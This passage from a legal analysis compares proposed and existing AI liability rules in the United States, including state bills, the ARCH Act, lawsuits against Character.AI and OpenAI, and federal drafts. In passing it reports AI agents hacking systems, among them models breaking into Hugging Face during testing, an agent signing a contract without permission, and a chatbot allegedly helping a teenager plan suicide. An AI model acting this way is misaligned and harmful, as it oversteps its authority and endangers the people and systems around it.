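This is close to the rule that makes employers pay for their employees' wrongs. Ramakrishnan counts such rules as strict liability because a developer can owe money without having been careless, though the victim still has to show that the machine behaved badly. That is fairly simple for driving, where courts have judged human drivers for a century, but much harder for a model that does in an hour what no person could do in a year.

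Some wrongs, such as fraud, which requires knowing that a statement is false, depend on a state of mind. The bill lets the court presume that a model had whatever state of mind a person would have had when acting the same way. The developer can try to disprove this, but not by arguing that machines have no minds.

A developer is not strictly liable if a user, or a company that modified the model, intended the harmful conduct or could reasonably have anticipated it. This would protect the developer in Ramakrishnan's example of the beginner who learns to hack from a model and steals cryptocurrency. It could also leave some victims without compensation. A user may know that an AI agent occasionally makes serious mistakes and still act reasonably in using it. If the agent then made such a mistake, the developer could argue that the user had anticipated it, and the user could argue that taking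 the risk was not negligent.

The developer has two defences:

- the model met the standard of care for humans who perform the same function;
- the model merely failed to do as well as its user wanted or expected, in a way that would not be wrongful in a human.

The developer of a doctor's AI system that missed a tumour could use either defence if a careful radiologist would have missed it too. Both defences largely repeat the requirement that the model's conduct be wrongful. The victim apparently has to prove that the model fell below the human standard, while the developer has to prove that it didn't. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the result depends on which provision the court applies.

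A Senate committee recommended holding S 358 for further study on 18 March 2025, the last action listed in FastDemocracy's *SB 358* (2025).

Carson tried again in February 2026 with H 8052, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026). The new bill drops the size threshold and the restriction to non-users, so it could apply to anyone who trains or fine-tunes any AI model. It also closes the gap over anticipated mistakes by excusing the developer only if the user or modifier intended the conduct or was negligent.

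In return, the new bill makes the two defences absolute, so that they also defeat claims under existing law. If a developer skipped a cheap fix that would have prevented a crash, the victim could sue for negligence today, even if the car drove as well as a careful human would have. Under H 8052 the victim probably could not, so the bill would leave some people worse off than they are now. The drafting is also careless, since the defences apply to a "covered model", a term the bill no longer defines.

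The Rhode Island Business Coalition (2026), which represents 6,280 businesses, opposed the new bill in March. Its letter still described the bill as one about harm to non-users.

### New York's A 8833

In June 2025 Assembly member Alex Bores introduced a very similar bill, the New York State Assembly's *Understanding Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). It has the same restriction to non-users, comparison with human conduct, presumption about states of mind and two defences. It would have the same problems with anticipated mistakes and the burden of proof.

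The main difference is who counts as a developer. New York's bill covers only models whose initial training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over 100 million dollars, and only the company that did that training is liable. A company that spends 50 million dollars fine-tuning someone else's model would be a developer in Rhode Island, if it used enough computing power, but not in New York. The New York bill has no category for derivative models. Its mention of companies that modify a model suggests that the original developer stays liable for modified copies, but a court would have to decide how much a model can change before it is no longer the same one.

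The Assembly's science and technology committee received the bill again on 7 January 2026, the last action listed in BillTrack50's *NY A08833* (2025). The bill will lapse when the 2025–2026 session closes at the end of 2026 unless the legislature passes it first.

Neither state's bill includes the punitive damages or compulsory insurance that Weil wanted. If the clinical trial system were a covered model, and the participants did not count as its users, the developer would probably owe them the 10 million dollars, because it would be wrongful for a human to deceive and coerce people. The developer would owe nothing for the 2 billion dollars of expected harm from a catastrophe unless the victims met the ordinary test for punitive damages.

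### The ARCH Act

The Future of Life Institute wrote the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, as a model for any state to adopt. It declares that developing, training and releasing a frontier model is an abnormally dangerous activity. The act has no legal force until a state passes it, but judges in that state would then no longer have to settle that question, which Weil expects them to find difficult. The institute has also drafted a separate product liability bill.

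It applies when an AI model causes any of the following:

- at least 100 deaths;
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or of anything else whose disruption would seriously weaken the state's security, economy, public health or safety;
- more than 1 billion dollars of property damage.

The developer must pay even if nobody was at fault and the same conduct by a human wouldn't be wrongful. The developer can't defend itself by showing that the model acted autonomously or unexpectedly. Both users and bystanders can bring claims, and the developer can't use its terms of service to force them into arbitration.

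The deaths and injuries can add up over 12 months and across all of one developer's models, so they need not happen in one disaster. Suppose 200 million people ask a developer's chatbot for medical advice, and one in 2 million dies each year because of a wrong but plausible answer. The developer would be strictly liable for all 100 deaths, even if the advice saved thousands of other people. If 99 people died, it would owe nothing under the act. The act would therefore cover much more than bioweapons and power cuts, and it could discourage the kind of medical help that Ramakrishnan wants to protect.

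To be liable, a company must have carried out a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations. It must also develop, maintain or control a model that works across at least two areas of thought, such as language and planning, and that could cause a catastrophe. The act excludes models built only for a single, well-defined task. The institute's summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), describes the threshold as a property of the model, but the act applies it to the company, so a small model from a large developer could be covered.

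Liability extends to every frontier developer in the "chain of development", and victims can collect the full amount from any of them. The developers can then divide the cost according to how much each contributed to the harm. If a developer trains a new model on the outputs of another company's model, which is called distillation, the chain includes that company too. It could be liable for a model it never agreed to help build, unless its contribution was too remote to count as a legal cause.

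The act exempts deployers, cloud providers, end users, universities and companies that build products on someone else's model, unless a frontier developer controls them. Developers can't use contracts to make these companies reimburse them. The institute argues that large developers push liability onto small firms that can't test or repair the underlying model. That is a good reason to protect a shop that installs a chatbot, but a weaker reason to protect a startup that removes a model's safeguards. The startup would also be exempt, though its victims could still sue it for negligence.

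Under the model act, a developer that publishes a model's weights is liable for "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophes during the next five years, including those caused by models others derive from it. The act doesn't specify whether this clause replaces or adds to its general rule, which covers all catastrophic harm with no time limit. If the clause replaces the general rule for open models, a developer could reduce its liability by publishing the weights, even though it would lose control of the model. If the clause only adds to the general rule, the five-year limit has very little effect.

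Victims would have six years to sue after discovering the injury. The state's Attorney General could also seek penalties of up to $5 million per violation, or more for attacks on infrastructure. The act doesn't say what counts as a violation, and this is unclear because it makes developers liable for harm without imposing any duty they could violate.

Unlike Trout's nuclear-style scheme, the ARCH Act has no cap on liability and no insurance requirement. Weil also opposes a cap, because he wants developers to bear the risk of the worst outcomes. But the act applies only to disasters, the accidents developers are least able to pay for. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer worth $5 billion could pay at most 2.5 percent of the damages from a $200 billion catastrophe. Weil designed his punitive damages to deal with this problem, but the act includes neither them nor a substitute.

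### How the designs differ

| | Rhode Island, 2025 | New York | ARCH Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The company that trained or heavily fine-tuned the model | The company that first trained the model | Any frontier developer in the chain |
| Who can claim | Non-users | Non-users | Anyone harmed |
| Smallest harm covered | One injury | One injury | A catastrophe, or enough smaller harms within a year |
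| Must the model's conduct be wrongful in a human? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Is the developer excused if the user intended the harm? | Yes | Yes | Not automatically |

The state bills are suited to accidents in which a powerful AI agent does something plainly wrong to one person or a few. They would not make the developer liable if a terrorist used a model to make a weapon, because the user intended the harm. The ARCH Act could make the developer pay for that attack, but it would cover almost no ordinary accidents. A state could pass both kinds of law with little overlap.

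### The drone accident

The pedestrian would probably get nothing under the 2025 Rhode Island bill or the New York bill, because the drone's software is unlikely to meet their size thresholds, just as it was unlikely to meet SB 1047's.

If the drone did run on a covered model, the pedestrian would have to show that a human pilot who flew the same way would have been negligent. The pedestrian would not have to show that the companies were careless, which nobody in this example can do. If the drone flew into a clearly visible person on a calm day, a jury could well decide that a careful pilot would have avoided the collision, and the developer would owe the full 400,000 euros. If a sudden gust blew the drone off course, the developer would owe nothing. The developer could also argue that the delivery company, as the user, should have anticipated an occasional collision. The delivery company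 would owe nothing under either bill.

The ARCH Act would not help the injured pedestrian, because one injury falls far short of the catastrophe it requires. The act also excludes models built for a single task and exempts the delivery company. Even if the software counted as a frontier model, 499 equally serious injuries in a year would not qualify as a catastrophe.

Rhode Island's 2026 bill is the only one likely to apply to this drone, because that bill has no size threshold. The pedestrian would still have to prove that a human pilot would have been negligent. If the developer proved that a human pilot would not have been negligent, it would probably be protected from negligence and product liability claims as well.

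## Treating AI as a product in American law

Legislatures have not passed any of the bills that would make AI developers strictly liable, so Americans injured by AI mostly rely on older law. Of that law, product liability is closest to strict liability, but a claimant has to persuade the court that software is a product. If the court considers a chatbot a service, the claimant must usually prove negligence. If it considers the chatbot's answers protected speech, the First Amendment may defeat both kinds of claim.

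American courts traditionally treated software as a service, according to Jamie Lanphear, a product liability lawyer at Reed Smith who writes from the defendants' side. Courts have recently started to move toward treating it as a product.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after ten months of using Character.AI, an app for talking to chatbots that play characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the app was a service and its output was speech. On 21 May 2025, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida mostly refused in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. At that stage a judge assumes the claimant's allegations are true, so the order does not establish that the app was defective or that it caused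 the death.

Earlier law gave the judge little guidance on whether the app was a product. The Second Restatement gives only examples, such as a car, a water heater and a chair. The Third defines a product as tangible personal property, but includes other things, such as electricity, if companies distribute them and people use them much like tangible property. It excludes services, although UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* points out that the Restatement drafters' notes mention many commentators who wanted software to count as a product.

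Courts have generally refused to treat ideas, words and images as products. One court rejected a product claim by a mother who said that a video game had inspired a player to stab her son. But a Florida court held that the ride-hailing company Lyft's app was a product, in a case about how the app worked rather than any idea it expressed. A person hit by a Lyft driver had blamed the app for distracting the driver.

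The judge in *Garcia* made the same distinction, treating Character.AI as a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about "ideas or expressions within the app". Garcia could therefore pursue her complaints that the app did not check users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and used human mannerisms such as stuttering.

This line is much harder to draw for a chatbot than for Lyft's app, because the chatbot's words did the alleged harm. The judge reasoned that the design defects had made the harmful conversations possible. That is plausible for missing age checks, since an age check can keep a child out of the app. It is less clear for a model that its developer trained to be agreeable, because that design shows only in what the model writes. If every harmful sentence counts as the result of a design choice, the exception for ideas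 and expressions protects very little.

On the First Amendment, the judge held that Character Technologies could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech at that stage. She drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion in a 2024 Supreme Court case about social media. Barrett thought an algorithm that removes posts with a particular message carries out its owner's choice to exclude that message. She doubted whether the same is true if the owner tells an AI system to remove "hateful" posts and leaves it to decide what that means.

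Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for families suing Character.AI, makes a similar argument in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*. He says a chatbot's output does not communicate anyone's thoughts because, once the developer has set rough parameters, the chatbot is "on its own". An opponent quoted in the same article replies that without protection for the output, governments could restrict which viewpoints people get from chatbots. That is a serious concern, but a damages claim over missing age checks would not restrict any viewpoint.

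The free speech organisation FIRE, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, calls the judge's First Amendment analysis "cursory" and notes that defendants have no automatic right to appeal such a ruling immediately. The parties then settled, so no higher court reviewed the ruling. Law professor and blogger Eric Goldman suggests in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like this one may give claimants false hope.

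The order also allowed claims against Google to continue. Under the rule the court applied, a component's maker is liable if the component was defective and caused the harm, or if the maker substantially helped build it into a product and this made the product defective. Garcia alleged that engineers had first built the underlying model at Google and that the app could not have run without Google's computing services. A company that merely published similar technology would not have been liable as a component maker.

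### Raine and the other suits against OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Their amended complaint, Edelson PC's *Raine v. OpenAI, Inc*, has seven counts:

- strict product liability for a defective design, and for failure to warn;
- negligence in the design, and in failing to warn;
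- unfair competition under California law;
- wrongful death, which compensates the family;
- a survival action, which continues the claims Adam could have brought himself.

The two negligence counts cover the same faults as the two strict liability counts. If the court decides that ChatGPT is not a product, the parents can still try to prove that OpenAI was careless.

The complaint describes the death as the predictable result of deliberate design choices, including ChatGPT's memory for intimate details and its tendency to agree with users. It also alleges that OpenAI weakened its safety rules days before launching GPT-4o in May 2024. ChatGPT had originally refused to discuss self-harm, but OpenAI allegedly instructed it to stay in such conversations. OpenAI responded that Adam's misuse of ChatGPT caused his actions (Kang, 2025, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*).

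*Raine* is now one of many cases. On 3 February 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered that twelve suits be coordinated (Superior Court of California, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). OpenAI supported coordination and the Raines opposed it. The order paused the suits until a judge took charge of all of them. By July there were about two dozen, and the claimants' lawyers expected 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). Swift expects the litigation to last for years. In December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026) described the families as still finding out whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

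Some of the victims took no part in the ChatGPT conversations at issue. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. A suit in California state court concerns her death, and a federal suit by his estate concerns his. Both claim strict liability and negligence. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause the estate's case while the state court handled the suit over Adams's death, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

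Seven families of victims of a Canadian school shooting also sued that month. They allege that ChatGPT's design is inherently dangerous and that OpenAI chose not to warn the police about the attacker, as Field (2026) reports in *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT Role In Canada School Shooting*. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a claim over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It argues that it could not have known what the attacker planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. This argument is strong against a claim that OpenAI should have warned somebody, but weaker against a design claim, which depends on whether the product was too dangerous for foreseeable users in general.

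State governments have also sued OpenAI, first Florida in June 2026 and then eight more states on 14 October. They mainly allege that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were not (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Iowa added a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, and the complaints cite the models that broke into Hugging Face. Because these suits focus on what OpenAI told the public, they could succeed even if courts decide that chatbots are not products.

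Claims over social media are further along. Courts have disagreed about whether a platform is a product, but in March 2026 verdicts in New Mexico and California held prominent companies liable for harm to minors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026). Those verdicts are a reason to think such suits offer more than false hope, though companies can appeal.

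### How a court decides that a design is defective

Even if a chatbot is a product, the claimant has to prove a defect. States use two main tests for a product's design.

Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The Raines rely on this test, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). It suits their case because most people know that chatbots get facts wrong, but few would expect one to help a teenager plan his suicide, as the complaint alleges this one did. The test is less useful when everyday experience gives people no clear expectation, for example about how often a medical chatbot should miss a rare disease. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), California's Supreme Court limited the test to cases in which ordinary users' experience can settle how safe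 the product should be.

The other test compares the product with a safer version. Under the Third Restatement, a claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. Under California's version, once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the company must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Florida's Supreme Court declined in 2015 to require proof of an alternative design and kept the consumer expectations test, so the same chatbot could be defective in one state and not in another.

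The alternative design test reintroduces much of negligence. A jury weighs the safer design's added expense and lost usefulness against the harm it would have prevented, which is almost the same comparison as in Judge Hand's formula. In the earlier example of a possible billion-dollar accident, the model would probably be defective if the developer skipped the safety work, but not if it did the work. The developer would therefore release the model at a loss to society, just as it would under negligence.

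The test doesn't cover this loss because withholding a product doesn't count as an alternative design. The Third Restatement's commentary mentions that some courts would hold a company liable even without an alternative design if the product is very dangerous and has little value. That exception would rarely apply to a general-purpose model with many good uses.

Product liability is still somewhat easier for the claimant than negligence, because the jury judges the product rather than the engineers' conduct. In California the company also has to justify its design, which helps the claimant when only the company has the test results.

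The Raines can propose a stronger alternative design than most claimants could, because they allege that OpenAI had already used one. If ChatGPT once refused to discuss self-harm, the safer design was clearly feasible. OpenAI could still argue that refusing was worse overall, for instance by turning away distressed people who had nobody else to talk to. A jury would have to estimate how many people each version helped and harmed, which is close to deciding whether OpenAI acted reasonably.

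Claims about warnings resemble negligence too. In California, even a strict liability claim for failure to warn can succeed only if scientists knew about the risk or could have discovered it at the time.

### Whether courts will go further

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, thinks courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they consider AI socially useful. He told Axios, in *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, that claimants would instead have to show negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. Negligence is harder to show while people still disagree about what counts as reasonable safety practice. But he expects negligence law to encourage better testing, as it has in computer security.

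The judge in *Garcia* allowed strict product liability claims to proceed, but she did not decide what would make the app defective. If courts choose the alternative design test, Calo could be right about the outcome even where the claim is called strict liability. He is probably also right about strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, but only in courts that follow the Second Restatement, because those courts still count an activity's usefulness in the company's favour.

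Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, is less worried about proof. She told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault without examining the car's data. That works because everyone knows what a driver should do at a red light, but courts have no equally clear rule for how a chatbot should talk to a lonely teenager.

The American Law Institute, which writes the Restatements, began a project on civil liability for AI in 2024. It chose to draft principles, which advise courts and legislators and suit an area with few decided cases.

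California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from avoiding liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The company can still dispute causation, foreseeability and fault, so the law does not create strict liability.

### The AI LEAD Act

Two senators, the Democrat Dick Durbin and the Republican Josh Hawley, introduced the federal AI LEAD Act in September 2025. Their summary, Durbin and Hawley's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, covers almost any software that uses algorithms to make or assist predictions, recommendations or decisions. The bill would settle the product question for the whole country and give victims four ways to sue a developer:

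- negligent design;
- negligent failure to warn;
- breach of an express warranty, meaning a specific promise about the product;
- strict liability for a defective condition that makes the product unreasonably dangerous.

Only the last is strict liability, and it still requires a defect. Lanphear objects that the bill leaves open what counts as a defect in software, but the bill would make some defects easier to prove. A product that breaks a safety law would automatically be defective with respect to the risks that law addresses, whereas the EU's new directive only presumes a defect. A court could also infer a defect from the kind of accident that a defect ordinarily causes. Lanphear doubts that anyone can say what "ordinarily" happens with a large model, since its behaviour depends on its training, its safeguards and what the user typed.

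The bill's definition of harm includes financial and reputational injury. It might therefore cover someone like Sebastian Heyneman, whose AI agent signed an expensive contract without his permission, if he could show that a defect caused the agent to do so.

A deployer would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. It would also be liable in place of a developer that is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. Suppose a hospital uses diagnostic software from a bankrupt startup, and a defect in it injures a patient. The hospital would owe whatever the startup would have owed, even if its own staff made no mistake. It could try to recover the money from the startup, but would probably get little. If the developer is in court and can pay, the judge would have to release a deployer that did nothing wrong.

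This rule partly solves the problem of developers that cannot pay and gives deployers a reason to avoid badly insured suppliers. It could also make hospitals and small businesses reluctant to buy from startups.

Under the act, states could pass stronger protections. The act would apply to any lawsuit filed after it became law, even over an earlier injury, which would expose developers to claims about models they released under different rules. Lanphear thought the bill unlikely to pass in its original form and recalled that senators blocked a federal product liability law in the 1980s. Unless it passes first, the bill lapses when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

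### New Jersey, Vermont and a model bill

New Jersey's A5607, introduced on 5 October 2026, would go further for chatbots. Providers would have a duty to ensure that using their chatbots "does not cause injury to a user", as Giella (2026) reports in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*. They could be liable even if they took all reasonable care, or if someone else supplied the chatbot to the user. The bill covers general-purpose and customer service chatbots, and applies to businesses that develop or offer them.

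How strict the New Jersey bill is depends on how courts would read it. The Second Restatement also makes the seller of a defective product liable despite "all possible care" and without a contract with the victim. If New Jersey's courts treated the bill as a version of that rule, the user would still have to prove a defect. But if they took the duty to ensure that a chatbot causes no injury literally, the user would have to prove only causation. A provider would then have to pay when a user was injured by relying on a sensible medical answer that happened to be wrong for that user. Ramakrishnan fears that this result would make chatbots refuse too often.

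The duty in New Jersey's A5607 protects only users, so it would not help someone like Suzanne Adams, who was killed by a user. Rhode Island's 2025 bill protects only non-users. The argument that companies should not impose risks on people who never accepted them supports Rhode Island's choice better than New Jersey's. On 19 October a committee advanced A5607 to the Assembly's appropriations committee by five votes to one, with one abstention.

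Vermont's H 792, introduced in January 2026, also calls AI systems products but keeps a negligence standard. According to BillTrack50's *VT H0792* (2026), anyone suing over an unsafe design would have to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care, knew or should have known of the danger, and had a feasible alternative. A safe harbour would also protect developers from liability if they test their systems, document them and disclose their risks. BillTrack50 lists no action since the bill was referred to a committee on the day it was introduced.

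The Future of Life Institute's product liability bill, Alex Tsalidis's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, falls between these two. It would make frontier models products and treat their outputs as part of the product. That would remove the distinction in *Garcia* between an app's design and its expressions, although a state law cannot override the First Amendment. The developer would count as the manufacturer unless it proved that somebody had altered the model unforeseeably and that the alteration caused the harm. Routine fine-tuning would not be enough. Unlike the institute's ARCH Act, this bill would also make deployers and distributors liable if their own acts helped cause the harm.

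The victim would still have to prove a defect. Courts would consider whether a person could realistically have stopped the model, whether the developer had reasonable safety protocols, and whether its testing was reasonable in scope, rigour and independence. Most of these factors concern the developer's conduct, so a developer with excellent procedures would have a good defence even if its model hurt someone. The bill's rule on records is more useful to victims, because developers would have to keep test results and logs for at least six years, and a court could draw conclusions against a developer that failed to produce them.

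| | AI LEAD Act | New Jersey A5607 | Vermont H 792 | Future of Life Institute's bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Nearly all AI | Chatbots | High-impact and generative AI | Frontier models |
| Can a careful developer be liable? | Yes, for a defect or a broken warranty | Yes | Only for a broken warranty | Yes, but its care counts against finding a defect |
| Can a deployer be liable? | If it modifies or misuses the system, or the developer cannot pay | Yes, if it offers the chatbot | If it modifies or misuses the system | Yes, if it helped to cause the harm |

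### The drone accident

The pedestrian would have little trouble showing that the drone's software is a product. Software that steers a drone expresses no ideas, so the First Amendment is irrelevant, and the ruling on Lyft's app is a helpful precedent. In states like Florida, strict product liability protects foreseeable bystanders, so the pedestrian need not have bought or used the drone. The pedestrian could sue the drone's manufacturer, and the AI developer as the maker of a component. The delivery company only used the drone, so a claim against it would normally require proof of negligence.

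The pedestrian's claim fails because nobody can show a defect. Many states let a jury infer a defect from a malfunction, but Lanphear notes that the claimant must usually rule out other reasonable causes, such as a gust of wind or poor maintenance. The pedestrian therefore recovers none of the 400,000 euros unless the evidence rules out those causes.

Even knowing exactly what happened might not help the pedestrian. Suppose a better sensor would have prevented the collision, but fitting it to the whole fleet would have cost 500,000 euros and prevented only this one accident. Under the alternative design test, leaving it out was reasonable and the drone was not defective. Full strict liability would not have led the company to buy the sensor either, because paying for the pedestrian's 400,000 euro loss is cheaper, but it would have moved that loss from the pedestrian to the company.

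Of the four bills, the AI LEAD Act gives the pedestrian the best chance of compensation, because a court could infer a defect if it thought such collisions ordinarily result from a defect. If it did and the developer was bankrupt, the delivery company would have to pay instead. New Jersey's bill does not cover drones, Vermont's would require proof of carelessness, and the Future of Life Institute's excludes models that perform a single task.

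## The 2026 dispute over extending or limiting developers' liability

While American courts were deciding whether a chatbot is a product, legislators were debating whether to increase or reduce AI developers' liability. In October 2026, members of Congress announced two proposals to make developers pay for harm done by AI agents. A bill in Illinois and another in Congress would instead protect developers that disclose information about their systems. Two federal drafts would affect what states can do. None of these proposals has become law.

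### The gap in existing law

The Trump administration has said that existing liability law would work better than new rules. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that safety is most certain when "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". A White House policy framework from earlier in the year seems less supportive of developer liability. The Fulcrum reports that in it the White House opposed holding developers responsible when other people misuse their tools, and asked Congress to avoid open-ended liability. The two positions are compatible only if developers should be liable for what their models do on their own but not for other people's misuse of them.

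Existing law handles the first kind of harm badly. The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires proof of intent. Axios describes an Australian case in which a man's AI agent allegedly got him a place in a fully booked fitness class by breaking into the booking system and removing another customer. If neither he nor the agent's developer meant it to hack anything, an American prosecutor would struggle to find anyone to charge. Stanciuc reports Gabriel Weil's warning that an agent could behave in ways that would send a person to court, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

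This is truer of criminal law than of tort law. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing on 30 September that victims could already use state tort law, as Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports. But victims would usually have to prove negligence or a defect. Hacking mostly causes purely financial losses, which negligence law rarely covers.

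By 9 October, AI companies had disclosed several incidents in which their own models hacked other companies and government websites. That day, a White House task force told developers to report such incidents and repair the harm. It threatened unspecified consequences (Eastland 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*), but its warning does not give victims a legal claim.

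### The CLAIM Act

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October as a discussion draft, a text that legislators publish for comment before introducing a bill. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Stanciuc reports that developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, which makes this strict liability.

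How strict the act is depends on what a victim must prove about the agent's conduct. If a victim had to prove only that an agent caused the harm, the act would impose strict liability in the narrow sense. If the agent's conduct also had to be wrongful by human standards, as in the Rhode Island and New York bills, a developer would not be liable for an accident that a careful person could not have avoided. The word "misconduct" in the title is some evidence for the second reading.

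### The Hawley and Murphy bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October. It would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and create both civil and criminal liability. A Taiwanese news report, 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, summarises its main clauses:

- a developer is liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place, and knew or should have known that its agent was able to hack;
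- an operator, meaning whoever runs the agent, is liable if it knew that the agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking;
- the federal and state attorneys general can prosecute developers and operators that commit, attempt or conspire in hacking offences.

Neither rule imposes strict liability, because the rule for developers is a duty of care and the rule for operators requires knowledge. The day before the hearing, Hawley had described the bill as covering "reckless" design. The clause as summarised is tougher on developers than that, because a developer can fail to take reasonable precautions without being reckless.

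Under the "should have known" standard, a developer could not escape liability by never testing whether its model can hack. Frontier developers do test for this, so most disputes would be about the safeguards. OpenAI, for example, was testing its models' hacking ability when they broke into Hugging Face's systems, so it could hardly have denied knowing about that ability. After a similar incident under this bill, the victim would have to show that the developer's sealed test environment was not good enough, whereas under the CLAIM Act the quality of that environment would not matter.

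Murphy wants executives to face prison if their products cause damage, which is harder to defend than civil liability. Ordinary tort law makes a careless company pay for damage, but imprisoning someone for a danger they merely should have noticed is much more severe, and prosecutors might hesitate to seek it.

Reports differ on whether the bill has been introduced. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, describes it as introduced, while LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, says the senators had announced plans to introduce it.

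Ohm recommended going further. LaCasse reports that Ohm wants developers and deployers to be strictly liable when a cyber incident involving AI causes death or serious physical injury, and wants consumers to be able to sue over other losses from an AI agent's cyberattack. If an agent crashed a hospital's emergency room, one of Hawley's examples, a seriously injured patient could claim without proving that anyone was careless. This would reserve strict liability for the worst injuries, whoever caused them, and avoid having to decide which models are dangerous enough to include.

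### Illinois SB 3444

Illinois's SB 3444, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Act, would limit developers' liability for "critical harms". Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) lists these as killing or seriously injuring at least 100 people, destroying property worth $1 billion or more, and helping someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. A developer would be protected if it had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports. The bill covers models trained with more than $100 million of computing power.

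These thresholds are close to those of the Future of Life Institute's ARCH Act, which would make a developer pay for an accident that killed 100 people however careful the developer had been. SB 3444 would excuse even a careless developer for the same accident.

Recklessness usually means knowing about a serious risk and ignoring it, so the bill matters most for developers that are negligent but not reckless. Suppose the billion-dollar accident in the earlier example would consist of property damage and the developer has published its reports. If no court would consider skipping the safety work reckless, the developer keeps $6 million by skipping it and only $4.5 million by doing it, so it skips the work and society loses $4 million. Ordinary negligence law would have led a solvent developer to do the work.

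The threshold for property damage is also odd. A careless developer could owe $900 million for one accident and nothing for another that did $1 billion of damage.

The best argument for the bill is that it rewards openness. *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), a report from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls this kind of immunity a "carrot". Companies that no longer fear lawsuits can, in principle, be frank about what they do, which would ease Ramakrishnan's worry that developers avoid testing because the results help people who sue them. But California's SB 53 already requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols without offering them immunity, so Illinois would be giving up a lot for information that these companies must largely publish anyway.

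OpenAI supported SB 3444, saying it focuses on serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. Its representative Caitlin Niedermeyer also told Illinois legislators that she feared a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements". The bill was pending in April 2026, and no passage has been reported since. If passed, it would stop applying once Congress adopted overlapping legislation.

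### The RISE Act

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the RISE Act in 2025. It would protect developers from some civil claims when professionals such as doctors, lawyers and engineers use their systems at work. In return, developers would have to disclose enough for the professionals to judge the systems. NBC News reports that the bill does not apply to self-driving vehicles, or to developers that act recklessly or commit wilful misconduct.

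Lummis argues that licensed professionals are ultimately responsible for the advice they give. This makes sense when a doctor ignores a published warning that a system often misses a certain kind of tumour. It works badly when the doctor reads everything and uses the system sensibly, but it still misses the tumour because of a flaw nobody disclosed or knew about. The patient then has no negligence claim against the doctor, and the developer could be immune. The AI LEAD Act, by contrast, would let the patient sue the developer over the defect.

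Congress has not passed the RISE Act, and it will lapse in early January 2027 with the other unfinished bills.

### What the federal drafts would do to state law

Federal law can override, or preempt, state law. The effect on liability depends on whether a federal act blocks only state laws written for AI or also the ordinary tort claims that victims rely on now.

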